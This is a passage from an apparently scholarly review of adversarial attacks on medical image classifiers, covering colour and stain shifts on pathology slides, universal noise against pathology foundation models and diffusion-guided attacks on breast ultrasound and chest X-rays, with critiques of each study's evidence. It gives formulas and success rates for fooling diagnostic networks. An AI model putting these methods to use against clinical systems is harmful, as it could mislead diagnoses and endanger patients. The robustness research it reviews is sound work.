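Li and colleagues tested the attack on two public collections: HAM10000, with skin images in seven diagnostic classes, and APTOS 2019, with retinal photographs in five grades of diabetic retinopathy. They also merged each collection's classes into two. They generated the noise using one of four networks pre-trained on ImageNet and tested it on the other three and on an ensemble of all four. The table gives success rates averaged over these 16 combinations. VMI-FGSM is an iterative noise attack that smooths its gradients.

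| Images | LatAtk | Best other attack | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, seven classes | 54.8% | 38.5% (VMI-FGSM) | 18.2% |
| Skin, two classes | 37.4% | 35.9% (SMIA) | 21.8% |
| Retina, five classes | 90.3% | 83.4% (SMIA) | 79.6% |
| Retina, two classes | 89.0% | 82.1% (Carlini and Wagner) | 81.4% |

LatAtk had the highest average in all four tests, but its lead was large only on the seven-class skin task. On the two-class skin task, it led SMIA by less than two percentage points. Its success on the seven-class task depended heavily on the networks, ranging from 42.8% for noise made on Inception_V3 to 86.0% for noise made on ResNet50, both tested on DenseNet.

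The lead is uncertain because the results for VMI-FGSM, the strongest competitor, may contain an error. In the seven-class test, VMI-FGSM succeeded on 57.81% of images against ResNet50, whichever of the other three networks served as the surrogate. Its rates against DenseNet and Inception_V3 were also the same for all three surrogates, at 41.34% and 33.95% respectively. Separate attacks made on different networks would be very unlikely to agree to two decimal places.

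The attacks may also have been tested on different images. The test set contained 1,512 images, but every seven-class skin result for the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and SMIA corresponds to a whole number of images out of 192. Many of LatAtk's results do not. If some attacks were tested on only 192 images, their rates are less precise than LatAtk's.

The success rates also include some mistakes that the attack did not cause. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the surrogate classified the original image correctly and the target misclassifies the altered one, even if the target also misclassified the original. The four networks misclassified 9% to 13% of unaltered skin images and 13% to 18% of unaltered retinal photographs. These errors could account for a large part of the fast gradient sign method's 18.2% success rate on skin images, but only a small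 part of the rates near 90% on retinal photographs.

Those retinal results are hard to reconcile with the exposure study by Cheng and colleagues, where the fast gradient sign method rarely succeeded even with full access to the network and a strong noise budget. In the LatAtk study, the same method succeeded about 80% of the time on average, against networks other than the one used to make the attack images. The two studies used different photographs and mostly different networks, which may explain some of the gap. Pre-training can't explain it, because both studies used networks pre-trained on ImageNet. An attack's success rate on one retinal classifier is evidently a poor predictor of its success rate on another.

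Li and colleagues tested the mask and the texture term by removing each in turn. Both SSIM and the average success rate fell each time. The mask raises SSIM partly because it leaves the area outside the lesion unchanged. If a lesion covers a fifth of the picture and SSIM inside it is only 0.5, the average is still about 0.9. But a dermatologist would look mainly at the lesion, and Li and colleagues report no test with clinicians.

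The fall in success rate is more surprising, because removing a restriction gives the attacker more options. Perhaps the mask and the texture term helped the generator learn, or the results varied between training runs. Comparing several runs would help distinguish these explanations.

### Noise confined to fine detail

An attacker can also separate texture from the rest of the image by frequency. Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Slow waves (low frequencies) carry broad shading and large shapes, while fast waves (high frequencies) carry edges and fine texture. For example, a strip of pixels with the values 100, 104, 100 and 104 is a constant 102 plus an alternation of 2 above and below it. Adding −1, +1, −1 and +1 gives 99, 105, 99 and 105, which increases the alternation to 3 but leaves the constant at 102.

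*Frequency constraint-based adversarial attack on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a frequency constraint to restrict an attack on medical classifiers. A constraint that protects low frequencies leaves broad shading intact and confines the attacker's changes to fine detail, where tissue texture can hide some of the noise. It would exclude the smooth brightness changes of the X-ray attack, which mainly alter low frequencies.

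Attacks can target broad shading as well as fine detail. *On Frequency Domain Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) describes an attack on software that outlines structures in three-dimensional scans, and compares the effects of changing low, middle and high frequencies. If the changes in each band are equally strong, this comparison can help show whether a network depends more on broad shading or on fine texture.

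## Colour and stain changes in microscope slides

X-rays and CT scans are grey, so an attacker can alter only their brightness and texture. Microscope slides also have colour, which comes mostly from dyes. A thin slice of tissue is almost transparent, so laboratories stain it before a pathologist examines it, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei purplish blue, while eosin turns the rest of the cell and the material between cells pink.

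### The same tissue in different colours

H&E is used on over 80% of the slides stained worldwide, but its colours vary between laboratories. For *An international study of stain variability in histopathology* (2025), Dunn, Brettle and colleagues sent slices of cow intestine to 247 laboratories, which stained them by their routine methods. The researchers scanned all the slides on one scanner, so the differences came mainly from staining. They measured the difference between each slide's average colour and the mean of all the slides in units called ΔE. A ΔE of up to 1 is invisible, one between 1 and 2 takes close observation to see, and one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance.

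60% of the laboratories were within 2 of the mean colour, 94% within 5 and all within 10. Expert assessors passed every slide. About 40% of the laboratories therefore produced a colour that was visibly different from the average but still acceptable, so an unusual colour alone is not a sign of tampering. Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2026) sent colon, kidney and skin samples to 66 laboratories and also found that appearance often varied significantly (*Staining normalization in histopathology*).

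Slides vary in colour because of differences in the dyes, the staining procedure and the way laboratories preserve and cut the tissue. Scanners add further variation because manufacturers process colour differently. This variation can affect software that analyses the slides. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* describes a program that sorted parts of H&E slides into nuclei, cytoplasm (the rest of the cell), red blood cells and background. Correcting the stain raised its accuracy on cytoplasm from 62% to 97%, and on nuclei from 71% to 83%.

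### From colour to amounts of dye

To change a stain realistically, software must first estimate how much of each dye is present. Pixel values are awkward for this because dye absorbs a share of the light instead of subtracting a fixed amount. If one layer of dye lets half the light through, two layers let a quarter through. Taking a logarithm turns these shares into amounts that add up:

OD = −log(I / I_0)

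I is the pixel's value in one colour channel, I_0 is the value of clear glass, usually 255, and OD is the optical density. Each dye has a characteristic set of densities in red, green and blue, called its stain vector. A pixel with an amount h of haematoxylin and e of eosin then has

OD ≈ h · s_H + e · s_E

where s_H and s_E are the two stain vectors. The next table applies this to a purple pixel, using typical values for the vectors.

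| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 129 | 77 | 181 |
| Optical density | 0.68 | 1.20 | 0.34 |
| Haematoxylin, one unit | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Eosin, one unit | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

One unit of haematoxylin and half a unit of eosin give densities of 0.685, 1.195 and 0.345 in red, green and blue, which match the pixel's densities to within 0.01. With 50% more eosin, the pixel becomes (126, 60, 176). Red falls by 3 levels, green by 17 and blue by 5, so even this moderate change in one dye far exceeds a noise budget of 2 levels.

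Since stain vectors differ from slide to slide, software has to estimate them from the image. The standard method, Macenko's from 2009, converts the pixels to optical densities and discards those with hardly any dye. If the remaining pixels are all mixtures of two dyes, their densities in the three colour channels lie close to a plane. The software finds this plane by singular value decomposition, which identifies the directions in which data vary most. Within the plane, mixed pixels lie between the directions of the two pure dyes, so the method takes directions near the two extremes as the stain vectors.

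### Shifting every hue

Worst-case colour attacks began with everyday photographs and a much cruder description of colour. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, used HSV, which describes a pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (colourfulness) and value (brightness). Each runs from 0 to 1. The attack shifts the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same two amounts and leaves the value alone:

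minimise |δ_S| subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x), where H′ = (H + δ_H) mod 1, S′ = clip(S + δ_S, 0, 1) and V′ = V

The "mod 1" wraps the hue around the colour wheel, and "clip" keeps the saturation between 0 and 1. The purple pixel above has a hue of 0.75. Adding 0.25 brings the hue to 1, which wraps to 0 (red), and the pixel becomes (181, 77, 77), a brick red.

The attacker tries up to 1,000 random colour shifts per image, gradually allowing larger changes in saturation. The attack uses only the classifier's outputs and needs no gradients. Hosseini and Poovendran tested it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

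| Network | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Network trained to resist noise | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, trained with random colour shifts | 89.9% | 69.1% |

A single random hue shift made the ordinary network misclassify more than 14% of the images. Training against noise gave almost no protection. Training on colour shifts helped a lot, although the attack still lowered that network's accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

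The argument for calling these images adversarial is weaker for stained tissue than for everyday photographs. People recognise objects mainly by shape, so a green horse is still a horse, but colour helps a pathologist to tell nuclei from their surroundings. Many hue shifts would also produce impossible slides. For example, amounts of haematoxylin and eosin that match the brick red pixel's red and green values would give a blue value of about 204, not 77. Raising the saturation can also tint the clear glass around the tissue, which holds little dye. Even on everyday photographs, the attack was among those that failed the realism test by Fazlija and colleagues.

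Later attacks on photographs restricted the colours more carefully. *Natural Color Fool* (2022), for example, takes its colours from a library of colour distributions and refines the result with a surrogate network's gradients. Pathology researchers have used worst-case colours mainly to train classifiers, hoping to make them more accurate on slides from unfamiliar hospitals.

### Harmful colours as training data for cervical screening

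Cervical screening looks for abnormal cells in a smear, which usually has a different stain from H&E, with more dyes. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale cervical precancerous screening via AI-assisted cytology whole slide image analysis*, developed a screening system called STRIDE with 106,426 slides. Its colour training solves

minimise over θ, maximise over r: L(f_θ(X + r), Y) + L(f_θ(X), Y), subject to ‖r‖ < ρ

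X is the slide, Y its correct diagnosis and θ the network's weights. The perturbation r consists of only three numbers, one for each colour channel, so it changes colour without adding speckle. The software finds it in a single step:

r = ρ · g / ‖g‖_2

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to those three numbers. If g points in the direction (3, −4, 0) and ρ is 0.1, then r is (0.06, −0.08, 0). On a scale from 0 to 1, this adds about 15 levels of red and removes about 20 of green. The system applies such shifts in both RGB (red, green and blue) and HSV, with ρ = 0.1 for each, and trains on the original and altered slides together.

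Li, Sun and colleagues tested their system on 3,061 slides from ten centres that had supplied no training data. They measured specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, mainly at a setting where the system detects 95% of patients with lesions. The complete system's specificity was about 67%, compared with 35% for a system trained in two separate stages.

The researchers estimate that 25 points of this gain came from training the whole system together instead of in stages. That leaves about 7 points for the colour search and ordinary stain augmentation (random stain changes during training) combined. The system later reached a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 62.1% on more than 233,000 slides from 105 other centres. That evaluation did not include a version trained without the colour search for comparison.

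### CASA's search within the dyes

A shift in RGB or HSV can still produce colours that no stain would. Hong (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, avoids many of these by searching over the dyes themselves. The method, CASA, separates each H&E image by Macenko's method, alters the dyes and reassembles the image:

minimise over θ, maximise over δ_W and δ_h: L(f_θ(I_0 · exp(−(W + δ_W) · (h ⊙ (1 + δ_h)))), y)

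subject to ‖δ_W‖ ≤ τ_W and ‖δ_h‖ ≤ τ_H

W contains the two stain vectors and h the amounts of dye. δ_W changes the dyes' colours, while δ_h makes the staining stronger or weaker. The symbol ⊙ means that each amount has its own multiplier. The search takes five steps of projected gradient descent. Clear glass stays clear because it contains no dye.

Hong set the two limits from data instead of choosing them by hand. For each of 1,000 images from the training hospitals, Hong measured the angle between the image's stain vectors and the average ones, and how much its strongest staining differed from the average. The limits should cover 95% of images, but a sample might by chance contain too few extreme ones. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds this error:

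P(largest gap between F_n and F > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

For any value t, F_n(t) is the share of the n sampled images at or below t, and F(t) is the true share. With two limits and a total error allowance of 5%, ε is √(ln(80) / 2,000), or about 0.047. Hong therefore set each limit at the 99.7th percentile of the sample (0.95 + 0.047). The resulting limits were 20.2° for the angle and 0.987 for the change in dye amount.

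With 95% confidence, each limit covers at least 95% of images drawn from the same source as the sample. The mathematics does not support Hong's extension of this guarantee to the staining of a new hospital, because the inequality assumes independent draws from one population and the 1,000 images came from only three hospitals. If we count hospitals as the draws, n is 3 and ε is 0.85, which makes the bound useless. The same guarantee for new hospitals would need a sample of at least 877 hospitals. It would still cover only two summaries of the stain, not the classifier's accuracy within the limits.

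The limits are also very wide. A change of 0.987 can nearly double the amount of a dye or remove almost all of it. Without its haematoxylin, the purple pixel becomes (244, 154, 240), a pale pink. If this happened to every nucleus, it would be a content change, because much of the evidence for cancer could disappear while the training label stayed the same.

Hong tested CASA on detecting tumour tissue in Camelyon17-WILDS, a collection of lymph-node images from five hospitals. Three hospitals supplied the training images, a fourth the validation images and the fifth the test images. The table shows the average accuracy of a DenseNet-121 over five training runs and the variation between runs.

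| Training method | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CASA | 93.9 ± 1.6% | 84.9 ± 0.9% |
| Strong random stain changes | 88.4 ± 7.3% | 76.1 ± 13.5% |
| Weak random stain changes | 80.4 ± 6.6% | 66.1 ± 10.3% |
| No special training | 63.9 ± 11.3% | 36.1 ± 9.4% |
| Worst-case changes in HSV, contrast and sharpness | 56.4 ± 7.1% | 31.7 ± 14.9% |

CASA clearly improved on ordinary training and varied much less between runs. Its 5.5-point lead over strong random changes is less certain, because it is smaller than the variation between the random method's runs. The random method also did not use CASA's stain vectors or limits, so the lead may not come from CASA's search. Random changes within those limits would have shown whether the search helped. There was only one test hospital, so the ranking could differ at others.

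Neither CASA nor STRIDE was tested as an attack. The two papers report the benefits of training with their colour searches, but not how often those searches fool a classifier trained without them. Their results therefore do not show how dangerous a malicious stain change would be.

### How far ordinary staining moves a classifier

Some evidence about the danger of stain changes comes from tests that simulate realistic stains rather than search for a harmful colour. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on slides of bowel cancer in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*. They measured the dyes in a public collection of tissue with 91 combinations of stain and scanner, and chose four reference conditions: weak staining, strong staining, dyes of similar colour, and dyes of clearly different colour. They then separated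 the dyes in each test slide and recombined them to match each condition.

Schoenpflug and colleagues tested 306 classifiers on slides from 738 patients. The classifiers had to recognise microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that can influence treatment. The team trained 300 of them using features from three pathology foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on many slides. The other six were publicly available.

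On the original slides, the classifiers' AUC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. Across the original and simulated conditions, the gap between each classifier's highest and lowest AUC ranged from 0.007 to 0.079.

| Simulated condition | Median change in AUC | Largest drop in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Weak staining | −0.005 | 0.045 |
| Strong staining | +0.001 | 0.044 |
| Clearly different dye colours | −0.001 | 0.032 |
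| Similar dye colours | −0.006 | 0.078 |

The typical classifier hardly changed, but the worst lost nearly 0.08 when the two dyes looked alike. More accurate classifiers tended to vary slightly less, though the link was weak. Ten classifiers had an AUC above 0.90 and varied by less than 0.03. The conditions were plausible for this collection because the original slides already covered nearly the whole range of staining strength and an even wider range of colour differences between the dyes.

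An attacker could do more damage within the same range by choosing the most harmful condition for each patient, whereas the protocol applies one condition to every slide. AUC can also stay the same when individual diagnoses change, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks patients. If a stain raised every patient's score by 0.2, the ranking would not change, but some patients could cross the threshold for a positive result. Schoenpflug and colleagues list such score shifts as future work.

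*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* reports that changes in the brightness, contrast, rotation and reflection of skin images usually moved a classifier's melanoma probability very little, by a median of 0.014. Yet in one set of 101 lesions, 16 received inconsistent diagnoses. Rotation and reflection contributed to this count, so it does not isolate the effect of colour or brightness. Nobody optimised the changes against the classifier, so the test was not an attack.

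The causes of colour are also harder to separate in skin photographs than on slides. *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* (2026) points out that colour in these photographs combines the patient's skin tone with lighting and camera settings, and that a single number for skin tone cannot capture this combination.

### One noise pattern for every slide

Pixel noise can do much more damage to some of the same foundation models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, created a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern that an attacker adds unchanged to every image. It is a pixel-norm attack with an L∞ limit of 20 levels out of 255. The pattern solves

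minimise over δ: average over x of cos(F(x + δ), F(x)), subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ 20

F(x) is the list of features that the foundation model computes from image x. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. The attack therefore alters the image to make its features as different as possible from those of the original, without targeting a particular wrong diagnosis.

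Wang and colleagues made the pattern from 900 images in about 13 minutes, using the foundation model UNI2-h. They tested it on 7,180 image patches from other patients, using small classifiers that sorted the patches into nine kinds of bowel tissue.

| Foundation model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (used to make the pattern) | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | 97.2% | 25.5% |
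| Prov-GigaPath | 96.4% | 48.7% |

The attack left the classifier based on UNI2-h almost no more useful than guessing, which would give 11% accuracy among nine equally common classes. The pattern also transferred to models whose weights were not used to make it. On tumour images from a different collection, it lowered accuracy by about 20% across the seven models tested. Random noise with the same limit had almost no effect, so the damage came from the pattern's structure, not just its size.

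The attack trades strength for generality. When Wang and colleagues optimised separate noise for each image, accuracy fell to 0% on those images but was still 95% when the same noise was added to other images. Ignoring parts of the network's attention and hiding random parts of the noise during optimisation weakened the pattern against UNI2-h but improved its transfer. Optimising the pattern on several models in turn had a similar effect.

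UNI2-h also supplied the features for most of the ten classifiers that did best in the stain protocol. The AUC of those based on UNI2-h varied by only 0.009 to 0.013 across the simulated stains. Stability under ordinary stain variation evidently does not imply resistance to optimised noise, although the tasks and measures differ too much to compare the damage directly. How such classifiers would perform under an optimised stain change is still unknown.

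A pathologist might notice the noise. Wang and colleagues call the altered images almost indistinguishable from the originals, but 20 levels is a generous limit, and they acknowledge that the noise pattern often has a visible grid.

The noise forms a grid because it lines up with the edges of the small squares into which these foundation models divide each image. Software usually cuts a whole slide into patches before analysing it, so an attacker who alters the slide beforehand may need to know where the cuts will fall. The test images had also already been colour-corrected with Macenko's method, which could change noise added before that step. A change of stain does not depend on where the cuts fall, but colour correction could undo much of it.

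## Text-guided image generation against breast ultrasound classifiers

A short formula can describe plausible stain changes on an H&E slide, because two dyes produce most of the colour, but no comparable formula describes a plausible breast ultrasound scan. An attacker can instead use a generator trained on many images, as the CycleGAN attack on X-rays and skin images did. More recent attacks use diffusion models, which also accept text prompts.

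### Rebuilding an image under a prompt

A diffusion model is trained on images with random noise added, and it learns to predict that noise from the noisy image. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

Stable Diffusion, a widely used model, works on a compressed version of the image called the latent, z. Its encoder turns a 224 by 224 colour image into 3,136 numbers, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. At noise level t, from 1 to 1,000, the noisy latent is

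z_t = √a_t · z + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where ε is the random noise and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. The network predicts the noise as ε̂, and the software solves for the clean latent:

ẑ = (z_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̂) / √a_t

The prompt influences the prediction. A text encoder converts the words into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and the network takes these as a second input. Different embeddings can therefore lead to different predictions for the same noisy latent. Combining the two formulas gives the effect on the image:

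ẑ = z + √((1 − a_t) / a_t) · (ε − ε̂)

A perfect prediction restores the original latent, and an error shifts the result by an amount that depends on the noise level. With Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, the error is multiplied by about 0.22 at t = 50 and 1.6 at t = 500. An error of 0.5 in the prediction for one latent value shifts that value by about 0.11 at the lower noise level and 0.8 at the higher one.

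### How Prompt2Perturb tunes the text

In *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)*, presented at CVPR 2025, Medghalchi, Heidari and colleagues turn this prediction error into an attack. They start from a prompt such as "ultrasound image of malignant tumor in breast" and change its embeddings while keeping the words fixed. They describe this as updating the embeddings directly, but their algorithm adjusts the weights of the text encoder that produces them. The denoising network and the classifier stay frozen.

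Each of the 500 rounds picks a random noise level up to 50, adds fresh noise to the latent, rebuilds the image in a single step and shows it to the classifier. The gradient travels back through the decoder and the denoising network to the text encoder, whose weights change to

minimise −10^10 · L(f(x_adv), y) + mean of (ε − ε̂)²

The first term rewards a wrong diagnosis, and the second rewards accurate noise prediction, which keeps the rebuilt image close to the original. But the first term has a weight of ten billion, so the second has almost no influence. When Medghalchi and colleagues removed the second term, the success rate fell from 97% to 96% and SSIM from 0.81 to 0.80. They show one scan in which the second term seems to reduce streaks, but its relative weight is so small that the difference may be due to chance.

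Two other features do more to limit the change, though neither sets a fixed limit per pixel. The noise level stays low, and at the end the attacker keeps the rebuilt image with the smallest mean squared difference from the original. The attacker still has considerable freedom, because Stable Diffusion's text embeddings contain 59,136 numbers, more than the 50,176 pixels of a grey 224 by 224 image. The main restriction is that every change must pass through a generator trained to produce plausible pictures.

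The attack uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 as published, so it requires no retraining. It still depends on a large pre-trained model, but that model was trained on general images, so the attacker doesn't need a medical image generator. The attack is also white-box.

In the final paper, Medghalchi and colleagues say they tune only at low noise levels for efficiency and to confine the attack to edges and fine texture, which ultrasound settings also affect. Their 2024 preprint instead associated low-noise steps with coarse shapes, and the conference abstract of *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)* still refers to low-frequency noise. The final paper's account fits the formula better. At t = 50, the latent keeps about 98% of its strength and the noise has a strength of only about 22%, so large shapes remain easy to recover.

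Lowering the limit on t to 20 reduced the success rate to 83%, while raising it to 100 left the rate at 97%. The time per image rose from 98 seconds at a limit of 20 to 178 seconds at 50 and 280 seconds at 100. The reason for the increase is unclear, because the published algorithm does the same amount of work in each round whatever the limit.

### Success rates and image scores

Medghalchi and colleagues ran their tests on three public breast ultrasound datasets. BUSI has 780 images (437 benign, 210 malignant and 133 normal), BUS-BRA has 1,875 images of biopsy-confirmed tumours from 1,064 patients, and UDIAT has 163 images. They trained three kinds of classifier and attacked only validation images that the classifier had classified correctly.

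They compared their method with the fast gradient sign method (budget 0.05), projected gradient descent (budget 0.03, 200 steps) and Diff-PGD, which builds projected gradient descent into a diffusion process. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Dataset and classifier | FGSM | PGD | Diff-PGD | Prompt2Perturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUSI, DenseNet121 | 88 | 57 | 100 | 98 |
| BUSI, ResNet34 | 96 | 55 | 100 | 97 |
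| BUSI, SqueezeNet1.1 | 49 | 33 | 74 | 96 |
| BUS-BRA, DenseNet121 | 93 | 43 | 100 | 94 |
| BUS-BRA, ResNet34 | 81 | 31 | 100 | 93 |
| BUS-BRA, SqueezeNet1.1 | 69 | 43 | 75 | 74 |
| UDIAT, DenseNet121 | 97 | 17 | 100 | 86 |
| UDIAT, ResNet34 | 98 | 23 | 100 | 97 |
| UDIAT, SqueezeNet1.1 | 59 | 16 | 77 | 76 |

Prompt2Perturb is clearly effective, but Diff-PGD succeeded more often in eight of the nine cases. The results for projected gradient descent are implausibly low. Ma and colleagues brought medical classifiers close to zero accuracy with a far smaller budget. Also, 200 small steps should not do so much worse than one large step, even with a somewhat smaller budget. The comparison therefore can't show that Prompt2Perturb is stronger than a well-run noise attack. Medghalchi and colleagues also don't report how often a classifier errs on images rebuilt with the untuned prompt, so the rebuilding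 alone may account for some of the successes.

Besides SSIM, they used two scores on which lower is better. LPIPS compares two images through the internal responses of a pre-trained network. The Fréchet inception distance, FID, compares the feature statistics of two collections of images:

FID = ‖m_1 − m_2‖² + trace(C_1 + C_2 − 2 · (C_1 · C_2)^½)

where m_1 and m_2 are the mean features of the collections and C_1 and C_2 their covariances. These are the scores for BUSI with ResNet34:

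| Attack | LPIPS | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.41 | 0.81 | 131.6 |
| PGD | 0.25 | 0.37 | 332.0 |
| Diff-PGD | 0.31 | 0.84 | 117.5 |
| Prompt2Perturb | 0.12 | 0.81 | 43.0 |

Prompt2Perturb had the best FID in all nine cases. The SSIM and LPIPS scores are harder to trust. On UDIAT with DenseNet121, projected gradient descent has an SSIM of 0.11 and the fast gradient sign method has 0.77, even though the fast gradient sign method had the larger noise budget. The scores are supposed to cover only successful attacks, but SSIM and LPIPS both tend to be lower where the success rate is lower. Failed attacks may have been counted as zeros in the averages, though a few entries do not fit this explanation.

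The safest comparison is between Prompt2Perturb and Diff-PGD on DenseNet121 and ResNet34, where both attacks usually succeeded. Prompt2Perturb changed the scans less as measured by LPIPS (0.11 to 0.15, versus 0.27 to 0.31 for Diff-PGD), but Diff-PGD changed them less as measured by SSIM, with the higher score in all six cases.

### Speckle as camouflage and as evidence

Ultrasound images are grainy because tiny structures in tissue scatter the sound, and the returning waves reinforce or cancel one another. This grain, called speckle, lowers contrast and makes boundaries harder to define, according to *Quantification of ultrasonic texture intra-heterogeneity via volumetric stochastic modeling for tissue characterization*. Added grain may therefore escape notice in a breast scan even if it would stand out on a smooth patch of skin.

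Noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel can look wrong in an ultrasound image, because the scanner's sound pulse and beam determine the size and shape of real speckle. Medghalchi and colleagues describe the other attacks as leaving such "textured" noise. A generator can instead smooth real speckle away, and the result may look like a cleaner scan rather than a damaged one.

Stable Diffusion was not designed for ultrasound texture. *Hybrid Diffusion Model for Breast Ultrasound Image Augmentation* (Abir, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) used version 1.5 to generate BUSI-like images with an FID of 45.97, then reduced the FID to 33.29 with methods that better preserve the texture. Prompt2Perturb's FID of 43 to 48 on BUSI is surprisingly close to 45.97, given that it starts from real scans, although FID values from different experiments are only roughly comparable.

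Speckle also contains information about the tissue. One measure of it is the Nakagami parameter, which describes how echo power P varies within a region:

m = (mean of P)² / variance of P

Power that alternates between 1 and 3 has a mean of 2 and an m of 4, while power that alternates between 0 and 4 has the same mean but an m of 1. *Comparison of methods for texture analysis of QUS parametric images* reports that statistics of this kind identified malignancy with 92% sensitivity and 72% specificity in a study of 100 breast tumours. Those measurements used the echo signal, which contains more information than the finished image, but visible texture matters too. *Breast-Lesion Characterization using Textural Features of Quantitative Ultrasound Parametric Maps* explains that benign lesions often have even internal echoes, while malignant lesions often have uneven ones.

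According to the same source, texture varies with instrument settings, so an unusual grain doesn't prove tampering. *Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for fatty liver disease classification* (Byra, Styczynski and colleagues, 2020) exploited this variation by altering the method that turns echoes into an image, which fooled a liver classifier 48% of the time. In breast scans, a change of grain could therefore disguise an attack without altering the evidence for cancer, pass for a change of settings, or alter the evidence itself.

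### Whether the scan still shows the same diagnosis

Medghalchi and colleagues claim that the attacked scans keep their clinical meaning, but they report no assessment by anyone with clinical training. Their evidence consists of example images, similarity scores and a plot in which the classifier's features for attacked scans mix with those for real ones. None of this rules out a change in content. If an attacker swapped the scans of healthy and sick patients, FID would be zero and the feature plot would show perfect mixing, because the collection of images would be the same. The biopsy results in BUS-BRA stay the same however the images are altered, so they can't show whether an altered image still supports the diagnosis.

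A diffusion model can generate scans with signs of disease when given a diagnostic label. Xu, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Breast Ultrasound Images*, trained one on 9,705 scans labelled with BI-RADS categories, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging. Three radiologists then separated category 3 from categories 4 and 5, for which doctors recommend a biopsy. They recognised the category requested for a generated scan at least as well as the category of a real one, with AUCs of 0.745, 0.710 and 0.940 on real scans and, in the same order, 0.775, 0.805 and 0.980 on generated ones.

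Prompt2Perturb has less scope for this because its generator had no such training on labelled scans, and the attack starts from a real scan with little added noise. Naming the correct class in the prompt doesn't rule it out, though, because after hundreds of updates the embedding for "malignant" may no longer mean malignant. The attack is unlikely to remove a whole tumour, but it could smooth a ragged margin or even out the echoes inside a lesion.

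Like Prompt2Perturb, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, combined a diffusion model, a classifier's gradients and a penalty for departing from the original, but they used them to add or remove disease in retinal photographs. Experts could not tell the generated photographs from real ones and found clinically meaningful lesions in them. The process started halfway through the noise schedule and used a classifier trained to resist noise attacks, whose gradients correspond better to visible signs of disease. With an ordinary classifier, they warn, the result may look much like the original. Prompt2Perturb uses little noise and apparently ordinary classifiers, so it is more likely to produce a hidden adversarial change than the appearance of a new disease. This comparison supports Prompt2Perturb's claim indirectly but does not test it.

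A direct test would have radiologists diagnose the original and altered scans on separate occasions, without knowing which was which. They would also need to read some originals twice, to measure how often their diagnosis of the same scan changes. Because compression alone may disturb the speckle, they would need to read scans rebuilt with the untuned prompt as well. Asking only whether a scan looks real would not be enough, because a realistic scan can show the wrong disease.

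Researchers could also mask the lesion so that an attack can alter only its surroundings. If the attack still worked, a change to the lesion could not explain its success. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) does the opposite, letting a diffusion model redraw only the marked lesions to produce healthy versions of mammograms.

### The same idea on chest X-rays

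*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* adapts the method to X-rays and adds a clinical check. The attack tunes a placeholder in the prompt that has no fixed meaning. The classifier looks for partial lung collapse in one task and for 15 findings at once in the other. The table gives AUC.

| Task and attack | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse, no attack | 0.793 | 0.756 | 0.678 |
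| Collapse, PGD | 0.453 | 0.745 | 0.663 |
| Collapse, diffusion | 0.389 | 0.565 | 0.403 |
| Several diseases, no attack | 0.832 | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| Several diseases, PGD | 0.564 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| Several diseases, diffusion | 0.488 | 0.453 | 0.444 |

The diffusion attack did the most damage in every column, but the noise attacks again look weak. Projected gradient descent barely affected two of the networks on the collapse task. The diffusion attack must also have failed on many images, because the AUC would be 0 if it had reversed every prediction about lung collapse.

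Clinical interpretation changed more often in the task with several diseases than in the collapse task, though the attack did not necessarily disturb those images more. If a reader judged 15 findings independently and each had a 98% chance of staying the same, all 15 would stay the same about 74% of the time, which matches the study's figure. The study describes its clinical check as initial and recommends using several radiologists and formally measuring their agreement. It also acknowledges that SSIM, LPIPS and FID do not directly measure whether the signs of disease survive.

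Smoothing the attacked images raised the AUC only from 0.444 to 0.458, and JPEG compression raised it to 0.465. Both also did little against the noise attacks. Retraining with 75% attacked images worked better, but raised the AUC to only 0.536.

*CoRPA* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) went further and generated new X-rays from altered radiology reports. When the reports described different signs of the same disease, the attack's average success rate across seven classifiers was 47.3%. When they added signs of a second disease, it was 88.2%. The second experiment openly changed the images' medical content, and its scoring was strict because the classifier had to rank both the original and the added label in its top two. More than half of these images started from healthy patients, so a classifier that confidently recognised the added disease still counted as fooled if it did not also rank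 "healthy" in its top two.

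## Whether clinicians notice the changes

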